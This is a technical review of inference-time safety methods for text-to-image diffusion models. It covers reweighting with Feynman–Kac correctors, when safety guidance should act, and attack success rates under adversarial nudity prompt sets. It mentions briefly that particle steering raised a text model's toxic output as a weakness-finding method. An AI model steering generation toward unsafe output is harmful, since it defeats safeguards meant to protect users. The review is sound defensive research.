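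The bound includes score error only where the conditioned runs go, and a network that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate there. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) studied combined distributions whose typical samples are rare under each of the original distributions. They found that score errors often outweighed the mismatch and that Feynman–Kac correctors made the samples worse, since the weights come from the same faulty scores. Safe images for an adversarial prompt may pose this problem, because the model seldom produces them.

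The theorem also requires strictly positive potentials, which excludes a yes-or-no safety rule. Jaiswal and Farooque point out that other work has a similar restriction, requiring weights bounded away from zero. A detector's probability that an image is safe would qualify as a potential if it were never exactly zero, but unsafe images would then keep some probability of being generated.

### Weights that condition on a safe image

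Removing the bias helps only if the nominal target is the right one. For negative prompting at scale $\lambda$, the derived weight grows at the rate $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2\lambda(\lambda+1)|s(x,c_-) - s(x)|^2$. Reweighting by it corrects the samples toward $p(x)/P(c_- \mid x)^\lambda$. In the two-point example this target is wrong, and reweighting would bring the batch closer to it.

Conditioning requires a different weight. Choose any positive function $\psi_t(x)$ that starts at 1 for pure noise and ends, at $t = 0$, as 1 on safe images and 0 on unsafe ones. Let $p(x_s \mid x_t)$ be the model's own step and $q(x_s \mid x_t)$ the step with a heuristic push. After each step, multiply the particle's weight by

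$$\frac{\psi_s(x_s)}{\psi_t(x_t)} \times \frac{p(x_s \mid x_t)}{q(x_s \mid x_t)}$$

Over the whole run the intermediate values of $\psi$ cancel, leaving only the verdict on the finished image. The other ratio undoes the bias of the push. If the push moves the mean of a step by $u$ and the step's random noise is $z$, this ratio is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|u|^2}{2g^2\delta} - \frac{u \cdot z}{g\sqrt{\delta}}\right)$$

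*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind for rare events in general. It proves that the weighted samples converge to the model's own distribution restricted to the event as the number of particles grows. That distribution is the one the model produces with its learned score and finite steps, so neither counts as an error, as in rejection sampling. The push can be any heuristic that leaves every safe run possible. The formula needs a sampler that adds noise, because a deterministic one would make it divide by zero.

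The earlier prompt gives nude figures in 60% of its images, robed figures in 30% and swimmers in 10%. Suppose a heuristic push changes these shares to 10%, 45% and 45%. The nude figures get weight 0, while the robed figures get an average weight of $30/45 = 0.67$ and the swimmers $10/45 = 0.22$. Resampling then gives 75% robed figures and 25% swimmers, the same shares as redrawing.

The choice of $\psi$ affects only how many particles the correction needs. The best choice is the conditioning function $h$, so a learned estimate of $h$ could be used as $\psi$ even if its errors would bias guidance used alone. The effective share of the batch is $P(\text{safe})$ without any push or resampling, and close to 1 with the exact h-transform.

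### When no particle ends safely

Resampling can copy a promising particle, but it cannot produce a safe image if no particle reaches one. If 3.8% of a prompt's images are safe and 16 particles run independently without a push, there is a 54% chance that all of them end unsafely. Every final weight is then zero, so normalizing the weights would mean dividing zero by zero. Giving unsafe images a small positive weight would avoid that division, but the sampler would then return an unsafe image, so the operator has to start again or refuse the request.

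A push that makes 60% of the runs safe would reduce the chance of this failure to less than one in a million. But if the push almost never leads to robed figures, a small batch will contain none, and reweighting the runs cannot create them.

When 3.8% of images are safe, redrawing until one is safe takes about 26 runs on average, fewer than the 64 that Skreta and colleagues used per image. Particles become more attractive for rarer events. With a climate model, Subedi and colleagues estimated probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 for hot and dry extremes, 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling.

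The method also gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, no matter how poor the push is. Applied to safety, it would estimate the share of a prompt's images that are safe, which is the prior that Dynamic Negative Guidance lacks, but it would need a full batch of runs to do so.

### The missing safety test

There appears to be no published test of Feynman–Kac correctors on nudity, violence or other unsafe images. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) compares its method with four recent safety methods, none of which reweights a batch of runs. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) used particles to make a text model's output more toxic, which it proposes as a way to find weaknesses. With eight particles, the share of toxic text rose from 0.3% to 64.7%.

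In the closest image experiment, Takagi and Sugiyama removed Van Gogh's style by reweighting many runs. This is a milder test than removing nudity under the adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts, because a quarter of the unguided Van Gogh images counted as acceptable, compared with about 4% for the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

The prohibition is clearer in a robotics test by Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, where the generated grasps must avoid a named part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. Each method in the table produces 16 candidates and then picks one with a geometric check.

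| Sampler | Grasps that touch the forbidden part | Stable grasps that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Negative guidance | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| Guidance and resampling, deterministic steps | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| Guidance and resampling, random steps | 17.2% | 38.7% |

With deterministic steps, copies of a particle stayed identical, leaving only two to five distinct candidates out of 16. Violations were more frequent than without steering. With random steps, resampling recovered the stability lost to guidance but reduced violations by only 0.6 points. The weights are a heuristic score and do not correct for the push from guidance, so the grasps do not follow the model's distribution restricted to permitted grasps.

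For some rules about text, the weights can be computed exactly. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) studies text diffusion models that must produce a given format. An existing method samples a valid completion exactly at every step, but it keeps only some of the tokens and predicts the rest again later. Because those predictions change, the whole run is biased even though each step is exact. The paper corrects this bias with weights that target the h-transform. They can be computed exactly because a small automaton can add up the probability of all valid completions under the current predictions. An automaton of this kind can check text for listed words, but not for threats or insults in general.

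An October 2026 generalization could, in principle, bring the same idea to negative prompts. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, derive weights for almost any positive, differentiable function of several models' densities, with an optional reward. The safe distribution can take this form:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(x) \propto p(x) - P(\text{unsafe})\,p(x \mid \text{unsafe})$$

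An operator would still need the prior $P(\text{unsafe})$. The difference must be positive, but it is zero wherever every image is unsafe, and errors in the two learned models could make it negative. The method must track each model's density as well as its score, which requires estimates that are noisy in high dimensions. Mattar and Freedman have tested it only on bell curves and handwritten digits.

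## When during sampling the intervention should act

Several safety methods act during only part of a run, and their schedules conflict. Safe Denoiser corrects the prediction only in roughly the noisiest fifth of the run. Safe Latent Diffusion starts after ten steps by default, so that the composition can form first. Barrier filters must keep acting almost to the end.

Safety-Guided Flow (Kim et al., ICLR 2026) is the most direct attempt to settle when safety guidance should act. It comes from the group behind Safe Denoiser and also steers samples away from example images. The paper concludes from a theorem and experiments that guidance should act at the very start of sampling, but the exact theory of conditioning suggests almost the opposite.

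### A potential built from example images

Safety-Guided Flow measures how far an image $x$ lies from a negation set $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Its measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that depends only on the similarity between pairs of samples. The similarity here is $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\ell^2)$, with a width $\ell$. For a single image this gives the potential

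$$E(x) = k(x,x) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{N}\sum_i k(x,y_i)$$

The first term is always 1 and the second does not depend on $x$, so $E$ is a constant minus twice the average similarity to the examples. Its gradient is

$$\nabla E(x) = \frac{2\,\bar k(x)}{\ell^2}\,\left[x - m(x)\right]$$

where $\bar k(x)$ is the average similarity and $m(x)$ is the average of the examples, weighted by similarity. At each step inside a chosen time window, the sampler replaces the denoiser's prediction $D$ with $D + \lambda(t)\,\nabla E(D)$.

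With a fixed width, this push would fade quickly with distance. Doubling the distance would cut the similarity from 5% to 0.0006%. Kim and colleagues instead reset the width at every step so that the similarity is 5% at the typical distance of the nearest examples. The push then only halves when the distance doubles, so a harmless image far from every example still gets a push, even though the exact weight, the posterior odds, would be close to zero.

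### How far the earlier methods are special cases

Kim and colleagues present Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion as instances of this potential. For Safe Denoiser, they prove that the two pushes differ only by a positive factor, which is constant if both methods use the same fixed width and Safe Denoiser applies no threshold. But this result is about Safe Denoiser's algorithm, which leaves the density of safe images out of its weight. That density varies from state to state, so a schedule $\lambda(t)$ that depends only on time could not restore the exact odds.

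The claim about Shielded Diffusion is much weaker. At distance $d$ from an example, its push is $r - d$ inside a shield of radius $r$ and zero outside. The potential's push is $(2\lambda d/\ell^2)\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$. Kim and colleagues choose the width $\ell$ so that the two pushes agree at one distance, and they cut off the potential's push at the shield's edge. Suppose $r = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and the pushes match at $d = 0.5$, where both equal 0.5. Between $d = 0.1$ and $d = 0.9$, near the shield's edge, Shielded Diffusion's push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the potential's rises from 0.11 to 0.77.

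According to the paper's appendix, there may be no width at a given $\lambda$ for which the potential's push matches Shielded Diffusion's. With a radius of 60 and a prediction 45 away from the example, Shielded Diffusion moves the prediction by 15. At that distance, the potential's push is at most $0.033\lambda$ for any width, so $\lambda$ would have to be at least 459 to match it. The potential gives the three methods a common direction, but they differ in how strongly they push.

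### The critical-window theorem

The theorem uses a barrier function $b$ and measures time forward from the noise, so let $s = 1 - t$. A deterministic sampler with velocity $v$ then follows

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = v(x,s) + \lambda(s)\,\nabla E(x)$$

Kim and colleagues make two assumptions about states near the edge of the safe set, where $|b| \le \delta$:

$$\nabla b \cdot \nabla E \ge \mu > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\nabla b \cdot v| \le L(s)\,|b|$$

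The first assumption, alignment, is that moving away from the examples also moves the state toward safety. The second limits how fast the unguided sampler can move the state toward or away from the edge. For a deadline $s_c$, the theorem concludes that $b$ is at least $\delta$ at the deadline if

$$e^{\int_0^{s_c} L}\;b(x_0) + \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{\int_u^{s_c} L}\,\lambda(u)\,du \;\ge\; \delta$$

The exponential inside the second integral is larger for earlier times $u$. If $L = 3$ and the deadline is $s = 0.4$, a push at the start counts 3.3 times as much as an equal push at the deadline. An operator with a fixed total $\int\lambda$ should therefore apply it early. Guidance can stop after the deadline if the unguided sampler never leaves the safe set from then on.

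The drift assumption is very restrictive. On the edge $b = 0$, so the unguided velocity has no component across it. Without guidance, no run would cross the edge, and the outcome would depend only on which side the starting noise was on. Kim and colleagues call the assumption strong and defend it by arguing that the denoiser changes the image little near the end of a run. But the theorem requires the assumption at the beginning, when almost everything about the image is still undetermined.

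The proof also has a gap. The two assumptions give

$$\frac{db}{ds} \ge -L\,|b| + \mu\lambda$$

and the proof replaces $-L|b|$ with $Lb$, which is valid only where $b \le 0$. On the safe side the drift may carry the state back toward the edge, so that a margin gained early shrinks again and a late push is worth more than an early one. For a counterexample, let $b$ start at $0.5\delta$, apply no guidance, let the drift be $-Lb$, and let $\int L = 1$. The left side of the theorem's condition is then $1.36\delta$, which should guarantee $b \ge \delta$ at the deadline. The actual value is $0.18\delta$. The argument for early guidance therefore holds only while the run is on the unsafe side of the edge.

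### Longer, shorter and later windows

The experiments deserve more weight than the theorem. Kim and colleagues added their guidance to SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 sampling steps and the same 515 nude images as Safe Denoiser. They varied the time window in three ways and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of adversarial prompts.

| Test | Windows, in $t$ | Strength $\lambda$ |
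|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | From 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Equal budget | The same five | Lower for longer windows, so that $\lambda$ times length is 0.006 |
| Shifted window | 1 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.03 |

In all three tests, the ASR was lowest when guidance acted only from 1 to 0.8 or from 1 to 0.6. Extending the window further or moving it later raised the ASR. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern, except with the longest window on Ring-A-Bell.

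The results for equal budgets and shifted windows agree with the theorem, but those for equal strength do not. In the equal-strength tests, each longer window includes the shorter one and then adds more guidance. Extra guidance can only raise the left side of the theorem's condition, and under the alignment assumption it can only push the state further toward safety. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it explains why an operator may stop early but not why continuing makes images less safe. At least one assumption must fail late in the run, most likely alignment, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation.

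In a two-dimensional test with eight clusters in a ring, one of them unwanted, guidance throughout the run gave samples at a squared distance of 1.009 from the correct distribution, compared with 0.937 when guidance stopped halfway. Similarly, in the image examples, nudity that a short guidance window had removed came back as the window grew.

Another possible reason, which no experiment has isolated, is that the same $\lambda$ has a much larger effect late in the run. In a rectified-flow sampler with 50 equal steps, changing the prediction by $\Delta$ moves the next state by $0.02\Delta$ at $t = 1$, by $0.2\Delta$ at $t = 0.1$ and by $\Delta$ in the last step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a different noise schedule, but its last step also passes the whole change into the image. A wrong push early in the run is small, and the network has many steps left to turn the result into a plausible picture,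 whereas it has almost none after a wrong push near the end. Equalizing $\lambda$ times length doesn't correct for this.

The guidance strength of 0.03 is twenty times the value in the paper's main results, so the damage from long windows may partly reflect excessive strength. All the window tests on nudity prompts also used SAFREE, which applies its edited prompt only during the first five to nine steps, all between $t = 1$ and $t = 0.8$. SAFREE's overlap with the best window may partly explain that window's results. In the paper's memorization test, which did not use SAFREE, guidance over nearly the whole run left images less similar to the training pictures than guidance in the first fifth alone.

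### Why exact guidance has little to do early

The conditioning function $h_t(x)$, the probability that a noisy state will end as a safe image, becomes flatter as noise increases. Jaiswal and Farooque prove this in a few lines. Take two noise levels $s < t$. The noisier state $x_t$ contains no information about the clean image beyond what $x_s$ contains, so

$$h_t(x_t) = E\left[h_s(x_s) \mid x_t\right]$$

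The value at the noisier level is an average of values at the cleaner one. Averaging leaves the mean unchanged and cannot increase the spread. The law of total variance makes this exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_s) = \mathrm{Var}(h_t) + E\left[\mathrm{Var}(h_s \mid x_t)\right]$$

The last term is never negative, so the variance of $h$ never increases as noise grows. The paper also proves that the variance tends to zero as the image disappears into the noise.

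This variance determines what exact guidance achieves if it stops early. Suppose the h-transform acts from pure noise down to level $t$ and the sampler then continues unguided. At level $t$ the states follow the density $p_t h_t/P(\text{safe})$. The share of runs that end safely is the average of $h_t$ over those states:

$$\frac{E[h_t^2]}{P(\text{safe})} = P(\text{safe}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h_t)}{P(\text{safe})}$$

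The table applies this to the two-point example, in which 80% of the data are safe.

| Noise level at which exact guidance stops | Variance of $h$ | Safe endings |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 80% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0.078 | 89.8% |
| 0 | 0.16 | 100% |

Exact guidance therefore never gets worse when it lasts longer, unlike the constant push in the window experiments. Even if the exact correction starts late, every run still ends safely as long as it then acts until the end, because the correction grows without limit wherever $h$ approaches zero. The late start only distorts the proportions of the safe images, and hardly at all if $h$ is still nearly flat when the correction starts.

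Jaiswal and Farooque measured the flattening on MNIST, with a network trained to predict whether a noisy state will become a handwritten 3. The variance of its output fell 492-fold between noise levels 100 and 900 on a scale of 1,000. About a tenth of the digits are 3s, so the variance cannot exceed 0.09 at level 100 or, after the 492-fold drop, 0.0002 at level 900. Exact guidance that stopped at level 900 would raise the share of 3s from 10% to about 10.2%. The weight in Dynamic Negative Guidance accordingly starts small and grows only if the forming image resembles the unwanted content.

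But the push does not have to be strongest at the end. On CIFAR-10, Jaiswal and Farooque recorded its average size for two rules, one requiring an image to contain enough clearly red pixels and the other requiring its top half to be brighter than its bottom half. The second column gives the ratio $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ of noise to image in the state.

| Noise level | $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ | Push for red pixels | Push for a brighter top half |
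|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 157 | 0.067 | 0.163 |
| 799 | 25 | 0.118 | 0.358 |
| 699 | 12 | 0.209 | 0.489 |
| 599 | 6.1 | 0.276 | 0.372 |
| 399 | 2.0 | 0.376 | 0.090 |
| 199 | 0.72 | 0.232 | 0.023 |
| 99 | 0.34 | 0.143 | 0.012 |

The right time to intervene depends on what the rule excludes. The brightness rule concerns the coarsest structure of the picture, which the sampler determines early and has mostly fixed by level 399. The sampler fixes the amount of red later.

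A more general analysis by Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, explains the difference. They rank the features of clean images by how well a noisy state still predicts them. Each feature has a number $r_k(t)$ between 0 and 1, which falls toward zero as noise grows. Jaiswal and Farooque connect these numbers to $h$:

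$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \sum_k r_k(t)^2\,c_k^2$$

Here $c_k$ measures how much the safety rule depends on feature $k$. If the rule depends on durable features, $h$ stays informative at higher noise. Moreira and colleagues find that these numbers change abruptly during sampling and report that this change marks the best window for guidance. When Jaiswal and Farooque trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the sixteen largest values averaged 0.91 at levels 300 to 400, 0.56 at 500 to 600, and 0.05 at 800 and above.

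### Negative prompts that come too early

Work from 2024 on negative prompts also provides evidence against intervening in the first steps. Ban and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and examined its cross-attention maps, which indicate where in the picture each word of a prompt has an effect. When the ordinary prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the word "glasses" affected her face within four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt, it did not affect her face until the eighth step. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt from the same noisy image, and the sampler combines the two only by subtraction. The negative prompt therefore has nothing to act on until the face begins to form.

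Across ten pairs of prompts, negative nouns had the most influence around step 5. The influence of negative adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off around step 10, once there was an object to describe.

A negative prompt applied very early in sampling can produce the object it was meant to prevent. In one example, the ordinary prompt alone produced no glasses, but adding the negative prompt "glasses" during only the first three steps made them appear. Ban and colleagues explain that subtracting the shape of an object from a plain background leaves an imprint of that shape, which the network then treats as the beginning of an object. The network's noise predictions change little from one step to the next, so the object keeps forming after the negative prompt is removed.

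They then varied the starting step and counted how many consecutive steps it took to remove an object. Removal took about ten steps when it started at step 1 and about four when it started at step 6. After step 11, removal no longer worked.

The recommended window, steps 5 to 15, was chosen to remove objects without changing the rest of the picture. GPT-4V, a model that can describe images, judged the results for captions from six collections. Two column headings in the paper's table appear to be reversed. The reported success ratio implies that negative prompts removed the object in 63.5% of cases when they acted at every step and in 54.2% when they acted only in steps 5 to 15, so an operator who cares only about removal would keep the negative prompt on throughout. The shorter window produced the image closer to the original in 82.8% of comparisons.

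### Guidance intervals

Ordinary prompt guidance also works best when it is off during the first sampling steps. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, searched for the best range of noise levels in which to apply it. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, their largest model improved from an FID of 1.81 with guidance at every step to 1.40 with guidance in only 6 of 32 steps. Strong guidance at high noise made the images for a prompt resemble a handful of templates, while guidance at low noise made little difference. The best interval stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps.

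They also tried switching guidance on or off at single steps. These tests underestimated the harm, which suggests it builds up over consecutive steps. The same may be true of the long windows in Safety-Guided Flow, but Kim and colleagues did not test single steps.

This finding is easy to misapply to safety, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set the guidance scale to 1, not 0, outside the interval. The sampler therefore still follows the prompt with the strength that Bayes' rule gives. They show that guidance stronger than this does harm at high noise. The equivalent for a safety method would be to apply the exact correction at scale 1 early and a stronger one later, if at all. They also measure image quality and variety, not whether a forbidden kind of image appears.

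### The same windows measured in noise

Part of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared by noise level instead of time index. The same index corresponds to different noise levels in different models, because each model has its own schedule. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2 and XL all start at a noise-to-image ratio of 14.6. The MNIST model starts at 157, is still at 60 at level 900, and falls to 14.6 only at about level 730. Much of the 492-fold drop therefore happens at higher noise levels than Stable Diffusion uses.

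The table converts the windows to this ratio, using each model's noise schedule.

| Guidance and model | $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|
| Repulsion from nude images, Stable Diffusion 1.4, best windows | 14.6 to 5.1, or to 2.3 |
| Negative prompts, Stable Diffusion 2, steps 5 to 15 | about 7 to 1.6 |
| Extra prompt guidance, SDXL | 5.4 to 0.28 |
| Extra prompt guidance, ImageNet, best FID | 1.6 to 0.19 |
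| Learned $h$ for a brighter top half, CIFAR-10, strongest push | about 12 |
| Learned $h$ for red pixels, CIFAR-10, strongest push | about 2 |

Safety-Guided Flow still conflicts with the SDXL result of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, because its shortest window covers almost exactly the noise levels at which they turned extra guidance off. But the strongest push for the brightness rule falls in the same range, so $h$ can be informative there.

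How much a noisy latent reveals about whether the final image will be safe depends on how much safe and unsafe images differ. Suppose that, in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a prompt's safe and unsafe images differed on average by only 0.1 in each of the latent's 16,384 elements. The difference would have a length of 12.8. After the scaling applied during noising, that would be 0.88 standard deviations of the noise at the start of sampling and 2.5 at $t = 0.8$. If safe and unsafe images were equally common and varied little otherwise, an ideal classifier would be right about 67% of the time at the start and 89% at $t = 0.8$. As this hypothetical case shows, a state that looks like pure noise to a person can already favour one outcome strongly.

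### Why an early push may still work

The prompts differ too. Ban and colleagues removed incidental objects from harmless scenes, whereas Kim and colleagues used prompts written to produce nudity. The mixture formula for the denoiser shows why this matters. With $u$ as the probability of an unsafe ending, the exact change to the predicted image is

$$D_{\text{safe}} - D = u\,\left(D_{\text{safe}} - D_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

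From the first step on, the correction to the predicted image is 96% of the distance between the average unsafe and the average safe image for a prompt with 96% unsafe images, and 1% of that distance for a prompt with 1%. Because $h$ is flat at high noise, the correction is nearly the same for every starting noise, but it is still needed. It changes the state only slightly at first, because each early step adds only a small part of the predicted image to the state.

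Safety-Guided Flow applies its push to the predicted image. For adversarial prompts, a push of roughly constant size may therefore resemble the exact correction better early in sampling than later, when runs have diverged and each needs a different weight. This is an inference from the formula. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the average of a few hundred generated nude images gives the right direction.

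The limited strength of practical methods is another reason to start early. Exact guidance can start late because its push has no upper limit. A method with a fixed or capped weight cannot remove unwanted content once it has formed, as Ban and colleagues found after step 11, so it has to act while a modest push can still change the composition. A small object such as a pair of glasses is settled later than a figure's pose, which would explain why the best starting point for glasses is later.

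### An experiment that would decide

One experiment could separate the competing explanations, using prompts whose unguided images are unsafe about 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. For each prompt, an experimenter would pause unguided runs at ten noise levels and continue every paused state many times with fresh noise. The share of safe continuations estimates $h$ for that state, and the variance of these shares shows how much of the outcome is already determined. Jaiswal and Farooque did this on MNIST with 1,000 continuations from each of 50 states per noise level, so the method is practical, though it requires a lot of computation.

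The experimenter would then compare a constant repulsion with a learned $\nabla \log h$ at scale 1, in the same windows and without SAFREE. The experimenter would match the two by the energy of the push, because equal values of $\lambda$ have unequal effects. A second detector, not used to select examples or train $h$, would judge the images. The safe images from unguided runs would show the correct proportions.

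If longer windows made the constant push less safe but the learned correction safer, the harm would come from the push's form rather than its late timing. If both became less safe, errors from the network or the finite steps would be the more likely cause. If $h$ hardly varied before $t = 0.8$ in the paused runs, even for adversarial prompts, the success of the earliest window could not come from conditioning. The push would then be changing which images the model generates, much as editing the prompt does.

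## Safety gained and image quality lost on a common benchmark

Safe Denoiser, Safety-Guided Flow and Decoupled Safety Control act in different ways and at different times, but their papers use the same benchmark. Each paper adds its method to SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generates one image for each adversarial nudity prompt in three sets: 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. An attack counts as successful if NudeNet gives the image a nudity probability above 0.6. Each paper measures FID and CLIP score on images generated from 10,000 harmless COCO captions.

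| Safeguard | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, UnlearnDiff | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.7 | 30.4 |
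| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.167 | 21.0 | 30.4 |

*Decoupled Safety Control* has the least probabilistic justification and claims no formal results, yet it has the lowest attack success rate on every set and the lowest FID. Safe Denoiser starts from an exact identity, but its algorithm leaves out the density of safe images and so does not implement that identity. Its scores therefore don't count against the identity. Any strong enough push also lowers the attack success rate, whatever it does to the mixture of safe images. A sampler conditioned exactly on NudeNet classifying the image as safe would have an attack success rate of zero and would leave FID and CLIP score close to 25.0 and 31.4.

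### Four images against two

The first three rows are identical in all three papers, so they are a single measurement. Kim and colleagues first published them with Safe Denoiser, and gave no error bars because they lacked the computing resources. The next table converts the rates to counts and adds 95% Wilson intervals, which treat the prompts as independent draws.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
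|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 22 of 79 (19–39%) | 41 of 116 (27–44%) | 601 of 1,000 (57–63%) |
| + Safe Denoiser | 10 of 79 (7–22%) | 24 of 116 (14–29%) | 469 of 1,000 (44–50%) |
| + Safety-Guided Flow | 4 of 79 (2–12%) | 19 of 116 (11–24%) | 423 of 1,000 (39–45%) |
| + Decoupled Safety Control | 2 of 79 (1–9%) | 16 of 116 (9–21%) | 167 of 1,000 (15–19%) |

On Ring-A-Bell, the difference between 0.051 and 0.025 is the difference between four failed images and two. Both methods ran on the same prompts, so only prompts on which exactly one of them failed can separate them. In the best case for Decoupled Safety Control, there are two such prompts and both favour it. If the methods were equally safe, two such prompts would favour the same method half the time, so this is no evidence of a real difference. On UnlearnDiff the methods differ by three images, which is also too few to show one.

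The methods do score differently on MMA-Diffusion, the largest prompt set. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports a difference of 25.6 points there, with an interval of 22.4 to 28.8 from resampling the prompts. Safety-Guided Flow's 4.6-point lead over Safe Denoiser is much less certain, with an interval of about 0.2 to 9 if the two sets of images are treated as independent.

The intervals may still be too narrow for conclusions about attacks in general, because the prompts are not a random sample. The Ring-A-Bell set, for instance, is a selection from 285 prompts. Close rankings are also unreliable when each prompt is tested with a single image. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, three retrained models were compared on 200 prompts. With one seed per prompt, RECELER failed on 7 prompts, ESD on 9 and ACE on 11. With twenty seeds per prompt, RECELER failed on 251 of 4,000 images, ACE on 227 and ESD on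 212, so RECELER went from the fewest failures to the most.

The threshold also exaggerates some differences. The papers report the average nudity probability over all images, which does not depend on a cutoff. When Safety-Guided Flow replaces Safe Denoiser, the attack success rate falls by 60% on Ring-A-Bell and 21% on UnlearnDiff, but the average probability falls by only 21% and 4%. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from images whose probability moved from just above 0.6 to just below it.

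### What other judges see

NudeNet was also used to select the nude images that Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow steer away from. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) calls the use of NudeNet for both guidance and evaluation a circular dependency. It therefore adds two general vision-language models as judges. One of them, GPT-4o, refused to score some unsafe images, and the paper counts every refusal as unsafe.

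In *Decoupled Safety Control*, four automatic judges and five doctoral students assessed the same MMA-Diffusion images. The table gives the percentage judged unsafe. SLD stands for Safe Latent Diffusion, SGF for Safety-Guided Flow and DSC for Decoupled Safety Control.

| Judge | SLD + SGF | SAFREE + SGF | SLD + DSC | SAFREE + DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7 | 42.3 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| Q16 | 31.2 | 43.7 | 18.1 | 17.4 |
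| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1 | 51.4 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| People | 44.1 | 47.9 | 15.3 | 13.1 |

Decoupled Safety Control leads under every judge, but other conclusions depend on NudeNet. For example, Safety-Guided Flow is 12.6 points safer with Safe Latent Diffusion than with SAFREE when measured by NudeNet, but 3.8 points safer when judged by people.

People also judged more images from Safety-Guided Flow to be unsafe than NudeNet did, and fewer from Decoupled Safety Control. This is the pattern to expect when a method steers away from images that the detector selected. But Q16 played no part in the selection and its results show nearly the same pattern, so the detector's role in selecting the images is probably not the whole explanation.

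Across the seven kinds of harm in CoPro, adding Decoupled Safety Control to SAFREE lowered the average harm score from 0.153 to 0.088 under the original classifier, a fall of 42%. Under human judgment the fall was smaller, from 0.130 to 0.107, or 18%.

Even an accurate yes-or-no detector of unsafe content would not show when a safeguard has made images meaningless or irrelevant to the prompt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify as safe the meaningless noise that a collapsed sampler produces. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, therefore used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to sort images into four classes: safe, partly nude, fully nude and irrelevant to the prompt. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, RECE, which edits the model's weights with a closed-form formula, produced no fully nude images, but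 45.6% of its images were irrelevant.

The results of the same test depend heavily on how nudity is defined. With SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion prompts, Qwen3-VL classed 20.2% of images as fully nude and another 20.7% as partly nude. In the common benchmark, NudeNet flagged 60.1% of images for the same safeguard and prompt collection. Kil and colleagues count partly nude images as successes for the safeguard, so an operator with a stricter policy would rank the methods differently.

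NudeNet's threshold also varies between papers. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 0.7 to limit false alarms, but missed detections may be the larger problem. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on a deliberately simple set of images and found it 68% accurate, with 21% missed detections.

### Results on newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and the MMA-Diffusion attack targeted it specifically. On Stable Diffusion 3, 24 of the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded without a safeguard, compared with 63 on the older model. SAFREE reduced the 24 successes to 22. Kim and colleagues report 16 with Safe Denoiser, and *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 3 with its own method added to SAFREE. The drop from 22 to 3 is too large to be due to chance.

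The improvement in image quality on Stable Diffusion 3 is less certain. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports that FID fell from 22.99 with SAFREE alone to 17.54 with the combined method. The first figure matches the one in the Safe Denoiser paper, which says it computed FID from 10,000 images. The second apparently comes from the full set of 30,000 captions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this increase in sample size alone lowered the combined method's FID from 20.95 to 17.14. If the Stable Diffusion 3 comparison mixes the two sizes, much of the reported gain is an artifact of sample size.

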